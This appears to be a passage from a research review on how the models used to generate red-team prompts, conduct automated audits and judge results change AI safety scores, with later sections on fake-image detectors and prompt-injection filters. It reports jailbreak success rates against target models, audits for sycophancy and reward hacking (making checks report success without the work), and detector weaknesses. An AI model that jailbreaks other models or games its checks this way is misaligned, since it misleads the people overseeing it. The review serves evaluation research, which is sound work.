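Here g and t are the MMLU-Pro scores of the generator and the target, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. Each target has its own k and b. A large k means the target's failure rate rises steeply as the generator becomes more capable, and b sets the failure rate when the two are equally capable.

The published values give these predictions for two of the targets.

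| Target | Vicuna 7B as generator | Llama 3.3 70B as generator |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 35% | 96% |

Switching from the weak generator to the strong one roughly doubles Mistral's predicted failure rate and nearly triples Qwen's. Because Qwen's curve is steeper, the switch also reverses their ranking. The predictions are too rough to establish that these two models would rank in a different order, but they show how a difference in generator capability alone could alter a ranking.

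R² measures how well the curve fits, as the share of the variation in a target's failure rate that the curve accounts for. Since the target is fixed, all of that variation comes from changing the generator. R² averaged about 0.6 across targets, so on average capability explained more than half of the variation between generators. For individual targets, it ranged from 0.09 for Llama 2 13B to 0.82 for several Qwen models. The fit was poor for Llama 2 13B partly because hardly any generator succeeded against it. The fit was also weak for some of the most capable targets, with an R² of 0.29 for o3 and 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

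Part of the remaining 40% of the variation must be chance, because each failure rate came from only 50 harmful goals, which gives a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. The rest could come from differences in training, the generators' habits, or the limits of MMLU-Pro as a measure of skill at attacking, so the 40% does not measure fingerprints or family style. To find out whether family matters, an experimenter would have to compare generators from different families that are equally good at the task.

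Every generator succeeded more often with seeds from ClearHarm, another set of harmful requests, than with seeds from HarmBench. The correlation between capability and success was similar, at 0.62 on ClearHarm and 0.67 on HarmBench, for the one attack method that the team tried on both.

The ranking of attack methods by effectiveness varied between targets. The two methods that were weaker overall did better against the more robust targets, so a dataset built with only the method that was most successful overall could make those targets look safer than they are.

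### Which kinds of agreement hold?

The form of agreement between red-team datasets with the most support is in how they rank target models. Rankings agreed in Zhang et al. and Deniz et al. when the models that helped select the prompts changed, and they mostly agreed between plain requests and strong attacks. They disagreed when the tests measured different things or when targets had trained on one method's prompts. Developers rarely disclose which red-team prompts they train on, so a customer comparing commercial models can't easily rule out such training.

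A model's rate of unsafe responses differs from one dataset to another, even when both are based on the same harmful goals. A release limit such as "no more than 5% unsafe responses" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the set of prompts and how they are selected.

Two red-team datasets can produce similar failure rates but find different kinds of failures. In the experiment by Yun and colleagues, the untrained Qwen model failed on 90.3% of REINFORCE's prompts and 90.7% of GFlowNet's. But the paper's sample prompts from REINFORCE all concern non-violent crime, while those from GFlowNet all concern privacy.

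A dataset can also have a higher failure rate without exposing more kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the 200 harmful goals led to at least one unsafe response from each target. Their 500 most successful prompts exposed failures on 66.9% of the goals, compared with 66.7% for 500 random prompts, although their average failure rate was 29 points higher. Choosing the best prompts for each goal in turn lowered the failure rate to 73.3% but exposed failures on 85.4% of the goals.

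## What changes when a different model conducts the audit?

An auditor keeps writing inputs throughout the test, so it can influence the result at every turn, whereas a generator that writes a fixed dataset finishes before the target responds. In the few experiments that have swapped auditors, the swap sometimes raised every target's score by a similar amount and sometimes changed how the targets compared with each other.

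### What an auditor controls

In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, the auditor creates much of the test. A researcher writes a seed describing the situation to test. The auditor then plans the audit, sets the target's standing instructions, plays the user and invents any tools the target can use. If the target opens a file or sends an email, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue differently, and it decides when to stop.

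The seed leaves many of these choices to the auditor. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that auditors often filled the gaps in vague seeds with unrealistic details. Adding names, places and background to the seeds left the auditor less to invent.

Small differences between auditors also build up over a conversation. Suppose that at each turn there is a 10% chance that auditor B does something auditor A would not have done. After ten turns, 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the conversations have diverged. Under the total variation bound, a distance of 0.10 per turn allows a distance of up to 0.65 between whole conversations, so the failure rate can change by up to 65 percentage points.

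### Scenarios from different models

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced an Anthropic tool that splits an audit into four stages: analysing a description of the behaviour being tested, writing scenarios, conducting the conversations and scoring them. One model, the evaluator, normally does all four, but a tester can replace it with another model at a single stage.

In one experiment, only the model that wrote the scenarios changed. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 received the same instruction to write 100 single-question tests of political bias, and another model classified the questions. All four covered a similar spread of topics, but the questions differed in type and political slant. Claude and Grok mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi mostly asked about policy. Grok wrote the most questions with a strong Democratic slant. Kimi wrote significantly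 more questions with a conservative slant, and nearly all of GPT-5's were neutral.

These differences are in content as well as wording. A target that answers neutral questions fairly but goes along with a user's slant would probably look better on GPT-5's questions than on Grok's. But Gupta and colleagues did not report any target's results on the four sets, so the size of the generator's effect is unknown.

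The generator's settings also affected the political slant of the questions. Turning off Claude's extended reasoning made its questions almost evenly balanced across the political spectrum. Giving it two example questions, one from each side, made its questions more slanted in both directions. Two testers using the same generator with different settings could therefore produce politically different tests.

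### Different auditors with the same scenarios

Another experiment kept the scenarios fixed and changed the model that conducted them. Each target was a Claude model with hidden instructions to show an unusual trait, and the baseline was the same model without those instructions. A good auditor should produce a large gap between the target's scores and the baseline's. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 50 scenarios for each of three traits, four models conducted the conversations, and Opus 4.1 scored every conversation from 1 to 10.

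For a trait in which the target becomes more enthusiastic over a conversation, GPT-5 produced a gap of about 1 point, while the other three auditors produced gaps of about 6. A team that used only GPT-5 could easily have concluded that the altered model was almost normal.

Opus 4.1 produced the largest gaps overall, but it had also written the scenarios and judged the results, which may have helped it. In Gupta and colleagues' experience, GPT-5 is better at simulating complex technical environments such as coding projects. If so, the best auditor depends on the behaviour, and an auditor's success at finding one trait is weak evidence that it would find another.

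Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, compared two newer auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, on the same pair of targets, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5. Both auditors used Petri to audit the targets in coding tasks. The sycophancy test measured whether the target would approve a faulty code change under pressure from the user. The reward hacking test measured whether the target would make a project's checks report success without doing the work. In some audits, the auditor also received a real open-source codebase to build its scenario on.

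Three other models judged every conversation. Each score in the table is an average over 20 audits, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher is worse.

| Test | Auditor | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.70 | 3.35 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 7.40 | 2.35 |
| Sycophancy, with codebase | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Sycophancy, with codebase | Grok 4.5 | 6.50 | 2.80 |
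| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 3.85 | 4.78 |
| Reward hacking, with codebase | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.43 | 1.62 |
| Reward hacking, with codebase | Grok 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.32 |

On sycophancy without the codebase, Grok 4.5 was the safer target with both auditors. It led by 2.35 points when GPT-5.6 Sol conducted the audit and by 5.05 points when Grok 4.5 did. Based on the published confidence intervals, the 2.7-point difference between the leads has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

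With the codebase, the order of the targets reversed between auditors. Grok 4.5 scored 0.90 points worse than DeepSeek when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor and 3.70 points better when it audited itself. The 0.90-point gap is within its margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the targets may be tied in GPT-5.6 Sol's audits. A customer would still draw different conclusions from the two sets of audits.

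For reward hacking, by contrast, switching the auditor from GPT-5.6 Sol to Grok 4.5 without the codebase raised both targets' scores, by 2.2 and 3.1 points. Most of the change was an increase in harshness toward both targets. The judges also rated Grok's scenarios for this test as less realistic, which may partly explain the higher scores. With the codebase, all four scores were close to the minimum of 1, so the auditors may have agreed only because neither found much.

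Since Grok 4.5 was both an auditor and a target, self-bias could have affected the comparison. Measuring this bias would also require GPT-5.6 Sol as a target, but Slater and colleagues left it out because they expected high costs and many refusals. The results don't suggest that Grok's audits of itself consistently favored it. Grok received its lowest sycophancy score in those audits, but it also received the highest reward hacking score in the table when it audited itself without the codebase.

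The auditor's knowledge can affect scores as much as the choice of auditor model. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the summary of a related benchmark and transcripts of Grok 4.5 taking it, Grok's reward hacking score rose from 1.70 to 6.12, a larger change than switching auditors produced. The summary alone produced most of the increase, but the increase disappeared with differently worded seeds.

### Auditors that refuse or break down

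An auditor can also fail to carry out the test, and a safety-trained auditor may be least able to test the most dangerous behaviours. Slater and colleagues tried to measure whether the targets would build harmful features into software. In runs without the codebase, OpenAI's safeguards flagged GPT-5.6 Sol's work as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked it, so the comparison between auditors on this behaviour was incomplete.

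A failed audit can make the target look safe. In one of its 20 sycophancy audits of DeepSeek, Grok wrote its commands as ordinary text and no conversation took place. The audit received the lowest possible score, which is also the score for perfect behaviour. Excluding this audit would raise DeepSeek's average from 7.4 to about 7.7.

Changing the auditor does not always make a large difference. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) tested whether Gemma 4 26B could replace Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor and judge in a modified version of Bloom. It tried each model in each role and concluded that the two were interchangeable, with scores for the unwanted behaviour ranging from 89.6% to 99.5%. But the test covered only one target and one behaviour, and the modified version pushed the target towards that behaviour. Nearly every conversation scored close to the maximum, which left little room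 for the auditors to differ.

### Does the evaluator's reasoning effort change the ranking?

Gupta and colleagues also measured how stable a ranking was when they changed an audit's settings. They tested Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 for self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour its own work when asked to choose the best of several items. They changed the conversation length, the number of example transcripts and the evaluator's reasoning effort, one at a time.

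Kendall's W measures agreement among more than two rankings. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same average rank. For m rankings of n models,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)].

Each model's total is the sum of its ranks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With four models and four settings, identical rankings give totals of 4, 8, 12 and 16. The average is 10, so S is 36 + 4 + 4 + 36 = 80 and W is 1.

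| Setting | W | p |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Conversation length | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The p value is the chance of getting a W at least this high if every ranking were random. Random rankings at four settings have an average W of 0.25, so 0.38 is only slightly more agreement than chance would produce. Four models at four settings are too few to show whether the rankings agree, so a p of 0.21 does not show that reasoning effort changes the ranking. The difference between 0.38 and 0.63 is not reliable either, because the W of random rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.18 with samples this small.

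The higher W values are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Gupta and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model in nearly all configurations. If one of four models always ranks last, W can't be lower than 0.60, and it averages about 0.70 if the other three change places at random. We would therefore expect values like 0.63 and 0.66 if the audits reliably identified Sonnet 4.5 as the least biased model but provided almost no information about the order of the other three.

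The accompanying text says that Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased model when the reasoning effort changed. By this calculation, however, W could not be 0.38 if Sonnet 4.5 ranked least biased at all four effort levels, unless there were ties. The evaluator normally judges the conversations as well as conducting them, so the change in effort may also have affected the scoring.

### How much variation comes from the auditor?

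Comparing the auditor's effect with the judge's requires a crossed design that varies the target, the auditor and the judge. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall et al., 2026) uses one to validate SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing models in languages and sectors that have no safety benchmark.

The targets were Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, each in its usual version and an "abliterated" version with the tendency to refuse removed. The auditors and judges were the usual versions of those models and a fourth with 122 billion parameters. The team ran every combination in which the auditor and the judge were at least as large as the target, ten times each, on eight Norwegian scenarios. Judges of different sizes scored the same transcripts from 0 (least safe) to 100 (safest).

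The team measured each role's influence with partial eta-squared:

partial η² = SS(factor) / [SS(factor) + SS(residual)].

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. SS(factor) is the variation associated with changing one factor, such as the auditor, and SS(residual) is the variation that none of the factors explains. The denominator of each partial η² excludes the other two factors, so the three values are not shares of one total, and here they add up to about 1.05.

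The partial η² values can be converted into shares. If the residual is 100 units, the target's partial η² of 0.52 corresponds to about 107 units, because 107/(107 + 100) is about 0.52. The auditor and the judge come to about 40 and 33 units. The last column gives each figure's share of the total, and these shares are approximate because the design left out some combinations.

| Factor | Partial η² | 95% confidence interval | Approximate share |
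|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 0.41 to 0.62 | 38% |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.39 | 14% |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.34 | 12% |
| Residual | – | – | 36% |

The target mattered most, as it should in a useful test. The auditor and the judge were about equally important, and their confidence intervals overlap too much to say which mattered more.

Including the abliterated models made the targets unusually different from one another. Among the three ordinary models, which are closer to what a customer would compare, partial η² was 0.86 for the target, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge. By the same conversion as before, the auditor accounts for about 23% of the variation and the target for about 50%.

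All of these auditors belonged to one model family, so the 0.28 mostly reflects differences in size and capability. Auditors from different companies could also differ in style, choice of scenarios and how often they refuse to run the test. On the other hand, few testers would use a 4-billion-parameter model as an auditor, and including it probably increased the auditor's share.

Scores also varied between repeat runs of the same combination. For the ordinary targets, a single run's score on a scenario differed from the ten-run average by a mean of 8.3 points. Gautam and colleagues report that this gap shrank to 0.9 points with nine runs and conclude that ten are enough. But those nine runs came from the same ten, and leaving out one run moves the average by one-ninth of that run's distance from it. The gap would therefore shrink ninefold, from 8.3 to 0.92 points, however much the runs varied.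 A typical distance of 8.3 points implies a margin of error of about 7 points for a ten-run average on one scenario, though averaging over eight scenarios would reduce it.

### Do judge differences cancel out?

Gautam and colleagues argue that differences between judges matter less than these figures suggest. A strict judge lowers every target's score, so most of its effect cancels out when the tester subtracts one target's score from another's. They say that differences between auditors do not cancel this way, so the choice of auditor matters more than the choice of judge.

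To test this claim, it helps to write a score as a sum:

score = average + target + auditor + judge + (target × auditor) + (target × judge) + noise.

The auditor term is how much an auditor raises or lowers every target's score. The target × auditor interaction is any extra effect the auditor has on one particular target. When two targets have the same auditor and judge, subtracting their scores removes the auditor and judge terms but leaves the target × auditor and target × judge interactions. The claim is therefore that the target × auditor interaction is the larger of the two.

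The eta-squared values of 0.28 and 0.25 can't settle this, because the team's statistical model had no interaction terms. They describe effects that all targets share, which would cancel when targets are compared. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate judges' differences in strictness from their disagreements about ranking.

Other evidence also shows that differences between auditors don't always cancel out when targets are compared. With GPT-5 as the auditor, all the ordinary targets scored so low that the gaps between them almost disappeared. An auditor that makes every target fail may be ideal for finding problems but useless for choosing between models. The sycophancy audits by Slater and colleagues are even clearer evidence, because changing the auditor raised one target's score and lowered the other's. In their reward hacking results, however, the auditor differences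 mostly cancelled out.

The evidence that judge differences cancel out is weaker. Gautam and colleagues found that the larger judges usually scored within one step of GPT-5 on a five-step severity scale. But one step is worth 25 points on a scenario, so a judge that marked one target a step lower on a fifth of the scenarios would change the comparison by 5 points, as much as some of the differences the tool is meant to detect.

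The results on telling ordinary targets from abliterated ones also don't show that the judge matters less. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored higher than a randomly chosen run of the abliterated one. These are the results for the smallest target.

| | 35B judge | 122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 35B auditor | 0.970 | 0.955 |
| 122B auditor | 0.890 | 1.000 |

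Changing the judge moved the result by 0.11 with the 122B auditor, and changing the auditor moved it by 0.08 with the 35B judge. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the table doesn't show which role matters more.

Gautam and colleagues also applied their method to Petri, which scores each conversation on many dimensions. For the dimension called "admirable", partial η² was 0.26 for the judge, 0.20 for the target and close to zero for the auditor. For "concerning", it was highest for the target and no more than 0.16 for either the judge or the auditor. Whether the judge or the target matters more therefore depends on the dimension.

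Studies of fixed prompts show the judge's effect more clearly because they have no auditor. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed ratings from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Consistent differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The consistent differences would cancel out in a comparison of targets. Disagreements about particular responses would average out over many prompts unless a judge was systematically harsher on one target's responses.

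A different judge can still change how targets rank. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) compared rankings of targets under 12 versions of the judge's instructions. Kendall's tau averaged 0.89 when Claude Sonnet was always the judge and 0.74 when three models split the 12 versions between them. With 15 pairs of targets, the average number of reversed pairs rose from about one to about two. The three judges had different instructions, so the wording could be responsible for some of the drop in tau.

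Most, but not all, of the difference between judges probably cancels when a tester compares targets. No published experiment has used auditors and judges from several companies to measure both the auditor-target and judge-target interactions, so the claim that the auditor matters more is plausible but unproven.

### Averaging over several auditors

In its January 2026 results for Petri 2.0, Anthropic used two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Each audited every target once with each of 181 seeds, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then each scored every transcript. The resulting 1,086 scores per target are not independent, because each transcript has three scores and each seed has two transcripts.

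Using two auditors from different companies makes the result less dependent on either one. But the published charts show only averages over both auditors and all three judges, so readers can't see whether the auditors agreed. Averages can hide large differences between auditors. In Slater and colleagues' sycophancy audits with a codebase, DeepSeek averaged 5.30 across the two auditors and Grok 3.90, which makes Grok look moderately safer. But Grok had a large lead with one auditor and no lead with the other.

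Anthropic says it has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and it has kept using several auditors. According to *Petri*, a third-party summary of the method, the 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as auditors and three models as judges, and again averaged the scores over all of them.

Outside users may rely on a single auditor. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. In Meridian's version, *Inspect Petri*, users can set the auditor, target and judge separately, but the example in the documentation uses one auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a judge from the same family, Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who copies the example will get results that depend on that one auditor.

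Separate results for each auditor would be most useful when the reported differences are small. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as a "slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour in its automated audit. If this regression appeared with every auditor, it would be good evidence that the model had become slightly less safe. If it appeared with only one, it could reflect that auditor's choice of scenarios or way of conducting the conversations.

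## Do safety filters and fake-content detectors work on output from generators they were not tested on?

A fake-content detector checks whether an AI model made a text or picture, while a harm filter checks whether the content is harmful. A detector needs to find the traces that a generator leaves in its output, but a harm filter should ignore them, because a threat is equally harmful whoever wrote it. Results for detectors therefore show how much performance can depend on the generator, but they don't measure how much it does for harm filters.

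### Testing image detectors on held-out generators

Detectors of AI-made images have the longest record of tests on held-out generators. In the usual test, researchers train a detector on real pictures and one generator's pictures, then measure its accuracy on pictures from other generators. Many studies use GenImage, a benchmark with pictures of the same 1,000 kinds of object from each of eight generators, and take their generated training pictures only from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

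*SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on scientific figures. Software agents analysed published papers and wrote prompts, which Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5 used to draw new versions of the papers' figures. Each of the 50,379 Nano Banana figures has a GPT counterpart based on the same original. The team converted all the images to one format and matched their sizes so that a detector could not rely on those differences. The comparison therefore comes close to changing only the generator, although there were about twice as many GPT figures overall.

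The team trained nine detectors on each generator's figures. These are the shares of figures that one of them, called Effort, classified correctly.

| Effort trained on | Real figures | Nano Banana figures | GPT figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 99.72% | 97.57% | 28.40% |
| GPT | 99.92% | 51.95% | 98.99% |
| Both | 98.30% | 92.63% | 95.81% |

After training on Nano Banana's figures, the detector Effort caught nearly all of that generator's new figures but missed more than two thirds of GPT's. By the total variation bound, this 69-point gap in detection rates means the distance between the two generators' figures is at least 0.69. The other detectors also did worse on the generator they were not trained on. On average, detectors trained on Nano Banana caught 83.3% of its figures and 48.7% of GPT's, while those trained on GPT caught 87.5% of its figures and 26.1% of Nano Banana's.

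The ranking of detectors also changed with the generator. Among the nine trained on Nano Banana, Effort caught the second-largest share of Nano Banana's figures but the second-smallest share of GPT's. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only about 0.22. The rankings differ partly because some detectors flag too many figures as fake. FreqNet caught the second-largest share of GPT's figures, 73.83%, but it also flagged more than half of the real ones.

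Training on both generators helped most detectors, but this is weak evidence of how well they would do on a third. It also didn't always work on those two. PatchFor, a detector trained on both, caught 95.14% of GPT's figures but only 11.58% of Nano Banana's.

### Why pictures from a new generator pass as real

Many detectors use small regularities in the pixels, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels or patterns left when a generator enlarges an image. These regularities can identify an image generator much as word habits identify a language model. They often depend on the generator's design, so the patterns a detector has learned from one generator may be absent from another's images.

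*Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work to explain why most of the errors are fakes mistaken for real pictures. A detector trained on one generator tends to learn that pictures with a certain pattern are fake and everything else is real, so it classifies a new generator's pictures, which lack the pattern, as real. The results in *SciFigDetect* fit this explanation. When Hu and colleagues tested the nine detectors without any training on scientific figures, the detectors recognised at least 89% of the real figures but caught at most 15% of the fakes.

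The patterns are also fragile. The version of Effort trained on both generators averaged 95.58% accuracy on clean images but 71.60% after light JPEG compression, the kind that happens when someone saves or shares a picture.

A detector can also learn the subject matter of its training pictures instead of the traces a generator leaves. In *EIB-Net*, Zhang, Ma and Cao (2026) trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on pictures of bedrooms that were either real or generated by a model called ADM. With 20% of the training data, it correctly classified every bedroom in the validation set, but only 64.73% of pictures in a test covering a wide range of subjects, even though ADM had generated the fakes in both. Accuracy fell further, to 46.18%, when Stable Diffusion had generated the fakes. Most of the loss in this experiment came from the change of subject, so a test that changes the subject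 and the generator together can greatly overstate the generator's effect.

Wang and colleagues propose updating the detector as new generators appear. They arranged 27 generators by release date, from October 2017 to August 2024, and trained a detector on a few examples from each new one while limiting how much accuracy it lost on earlier ones. Its average accuracy was 92.20%. Because the detector is updated only after a new generator appears, this approach offers less protection in the first days after a release.

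### Detectors that hold up better

Zhang, Ma and Cao designed EIB-Net to detect a sign of AI generation that many generators share. They argue that generators learn to make the whole scene convincing and are penalized less for errors in plain areas such as sky or walls, which come out unnaturally smooth. EIB-Net divides a picture into 16 patches, examines only the smoothest one and compresses the features it extracts, so that little information about what the picture shows remains.

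After training on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector EIB-Net correctly classified 99.89% of the test images for that generator and averaged 83.51% across all eight generators in GenImage. That average includes Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two other generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, on which EIB-Net did just as well. On the remaining five, it averaged 73.7%, compared with 60.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. EIB-Net's lowest accuracy was 64.25%, on VQDM.

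Effort's 28.40% is the share of fakes it caught, whereas these accuracy scores on GenImage cover equal numbers of real and fake pictures. A detector that calls everything real would therefore score 50%. EIB-Net's near-perfect result on its training generator suggests that it recognises almost all real pictures. If so, its 64.25% accuracy on VQDM means it caught only about 29% of that generator's pictures. Averaging Effort's results on real and GPT figures in the same way gives 64.06%, almost the same as EIB-Net's worst result.

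A method from November 2026, described in *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does far better. It uses a large vision model, the Perception Encoder, to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then scales the lists so that each picture is a point on a sphere, with similar pictures close together. For each of 1,000 kinds of object, the AI-made pictures were, on average, some distance from the real ones. Part of this shift was in the same direction for all kinds of object, and the rest was similar for related kinds, such as different birds.

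The detector uses both parts of the shift:

1. It sorts the training pictures into 16 groups with similar content.
2. For each group i, it learns a reference point for real pictures, rᵢ, and one for fakes, fᵢ, on opposite sides of the group's centre. Their positions combine a shift common to all the groups with a local adjustment.
3. A small network moves each new picture's point by at most 30 degrees, to a position z that makes the comparison easier.
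4. The detector calculates a score and calls the picture fake if the score is zero or more:

score = Σ gᵢ × [d(z, rᵢ) − d(z, fᵢ)].

Here d is the angle between two points, and gᵢ is the weight of group i, which is larger the more the picture resembles that group. The score is positive when the picture is closer to the fake reference points than to the real ones. Because of the weights, the detector compares a picture of a bird mainly with real and fake pictures of similar things.

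The method was trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and averaged 97.19% over seven benchmarks, with a lowest score of 95.03%. The best of 11 rival detectors averaged 73.31%. The gap was widest on pictures from social media and art websites, where most rivals scored between 46% and 75%.

Much of the improvement comes from the vision model. A simple linear classifier on the same features averaged 88.08%, well above every rival, while the new scoring method averaged only 71.75% on features from CLIP, an older vision model. The linear classifier was also very good at scoring fakes higher than real pictures, and its main fault was a poorly placed cut-off, which made it flag about 23% of real pictures as fake. The new method reduced that to under 4%.

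The cut-off may still be sensitive to the detector's settings. On Chameleon, one of the seven benchmarks, accuracy was 96.07% with 16 groups but 73.87% with 64. Lowering the limit on movement from 30 degrees to 20 also reduced accuracy, to 88.00%. The final detector uses the settings that did best in these comparisons. If Guo and colleagues chose them for that reason, Chameleon was not fully held out.

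The method is weaker when real and fake pictures have the same content, so that nearly all the evidence is in the pixels. It was right only 67.12% of the time when the fakes were real photographs that a model had sharpened, and 79.17% when a model had brightened them. After training on an older generator, ProGAN, it also did worse than some rivals on the generators Midjourney (77.14%) and ADM (86.73%). The best rivals scored above 93% on each.

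### Image filters on real and AI-made pictures

Many older image filters were trained on photographs, but developers now use them on AI-made pictures too. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested whether they still work. The team searched for the same 158 phrases in LAION-5B, a collection of pictures from web pages, and Lexica, a gallery of pictures from Stable Diffusion and similar models. Three researchers labelled the results by hand, leaving about 10,000 pictures marked safe or unsafe. The team tested five conventional filters and three based on general vision-language models such as GPT-4V.

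Filters trained only on real pictures, such as NudeNet and NSFW_Detector, were less effective on AI-made ones. Qu and colleagues say this is because the AI-made pictures were noisier, often showed harmful subjects in an artistic style and sometimes combined several images in a grid.

People also paint violent scenes and make collages, and a filter that learned from photographs might miss those too, so an artistic style or a grid layout is not a trace of a particular generator. Lexica's users also chose what to draw and publish, so the two sources differ in more than who made the pictures. The experiment is good evidence that these filters need testing on AI-made pictures, but it can't isolate the effect of AI authorship and doesn't compare one generator with another.

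Qu and colleagues then built their own filter by fine-tuning LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on a set with many AI-made pictures. It was the most effective filter on five outside datasets. They credit this to the AI-made training pictures, but the new filter was also built on a more capable model than the conventional filters were.

### Hate-speech filters and generators that refuse

*HateBench* (2025) found that hate-speech filters tend to be less effective on the output of newer language models. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test with nine generators, giving them all the same prompts about 34 identity groups.

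Three of the nine generators, GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, wrote no hate speech, although GPT-4 had written 312 hateful texts in the original study. A tester can therefore measure how often a filter wrongly flags text from these three models, but not how often it misses their hate speech. GPT-3.5's total fell from 1,079 hateful texts in the original study to 455 in the new set. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote 1,253 of the new set's 5,054 hateful texts, more than any other generator. Any overall detection rate describes only the generators that still write hate speech when asked, which in this study were mostly small open models.

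Becker and colleagues also measured the generator effect unintentionally. They used GPT-5-mini to label the texts and checked its labels against the human ones in the original dataset. GPT-5-mini was about as accurate at deciding whether a text was hateful as the best dedicated filter in the original study. Its labels differed from the human ones for 6.2% of GPT-3.5's texts, 7.0% of Vicuna's, 16.7% of GPT-4's and 28.9% of those by OPT, an older Meta model. Switching generators could change GPT-5-mini's error rate by almost 23 percentage points, even though the generators had answered the same prompts.

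In most of these errors, GPT-5-mini labelled a harmless text hateful. Becker and colleagues note that the smaller models sometimes wrote nonsense, and that some texts contained profanity without being hateful. Such texts are hard for any filter to classify, whichever model writes them, so they are a more likely cause of the errors than fingerprints.

A judge's bias can also be mistaken for a change in the generator. OPT's count of hateful texts rose from 310 in the first study to 742 in the second, although its published weights had not changed. People labelled the first set and GPT-5-mini labelled the second, so GPT-5-mini's tendency to mark OPT's harmless texts as hateful probably explains part of the increase. OPT also gave far fewer responses that counted as refusals in the second study, and Becker and colleagues could not determine why.

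### When a harm filter learns to recognise synthetic text

A harm filter can accidentally become a fake-content detector if the harmful examples in its training data are machine-written and the safe ones are not. In *Fence*, a JPMorgan project, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small models to filter queries for two financial applications. The safe training examples were all real user queries and the unsafe ones were all synthetic, so a filter could do well in training just by flagging machine-written text.

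The test sets contained only real queries, labelled by people. A filter that relied on this shortcut would classify nearly all of them as safe, including the unsafe ones. In the test for off-topic queries, that would give a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) of about 0.44. A filter trained on simple synthetic data scored 0.45, so it may have learned little more than the shortcut.

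The team then improved the synthetic data by having a second model try to tell synthetic queries from real ones and explain its reasons. The team's system rewrote the generator's instructions to make the two harder to tell apart. Training on the new queries raised the score from 0.45 to 0.66. For prompt injection, where a user tries to override the application's instructions, the score rose from 0.86 to 0.92. The shortcut alone would score about 0.45 on prompt injection, so even the simpler filter had learned something about the attacks.

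These results suggest that a harm filter generalizes better when its synthetic training data are harder to recognise as synthetic. But the rewriting may also have improved the queries in other ways, and the tests used only 46 off-topic queries and 114 prompt injections.

When Lakara and colleagues also let the system rewrite the second model's instructions, that model developed the opposite problem. It drifted from looking for synthetic text to looking for harmful text, because in these data the synthetic text was also the harmful text. They had to keep the model's instructions fixed.

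### Training on text from 74 generators

One way to prevent the shortcut is to have each generator write both safe and unsafe examples. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 74 open models. Its filter, from Ant Group, protects AI agents from requests such as prompt injections and attempts to steal data. Each generator wrote pairs of similarly worded requests, one risky and one harmless, so its style was a poor clue to the right label. The team also balanced part of the data so that no generator dominated.

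The largest version of the filter, with 9 billion parameters, had an F1 of 96.95% on the team's own benchmark of requests and 91.29% on one adapted from five public datasets. This drop may understate the decline in performance, because F1 depends on the proportion of harmful requests, which was 46% in the first benchmark and 67% in the second. The published figures imply the following error rates.

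| | Own benchmark | Public datasets |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 96.95% | 91.29% |
| Harmful requests caught | 98.64% | 97.58% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 4.2% | 33.5% |
| F1 of a filter that flags everything | 63.4% | 80.5% |

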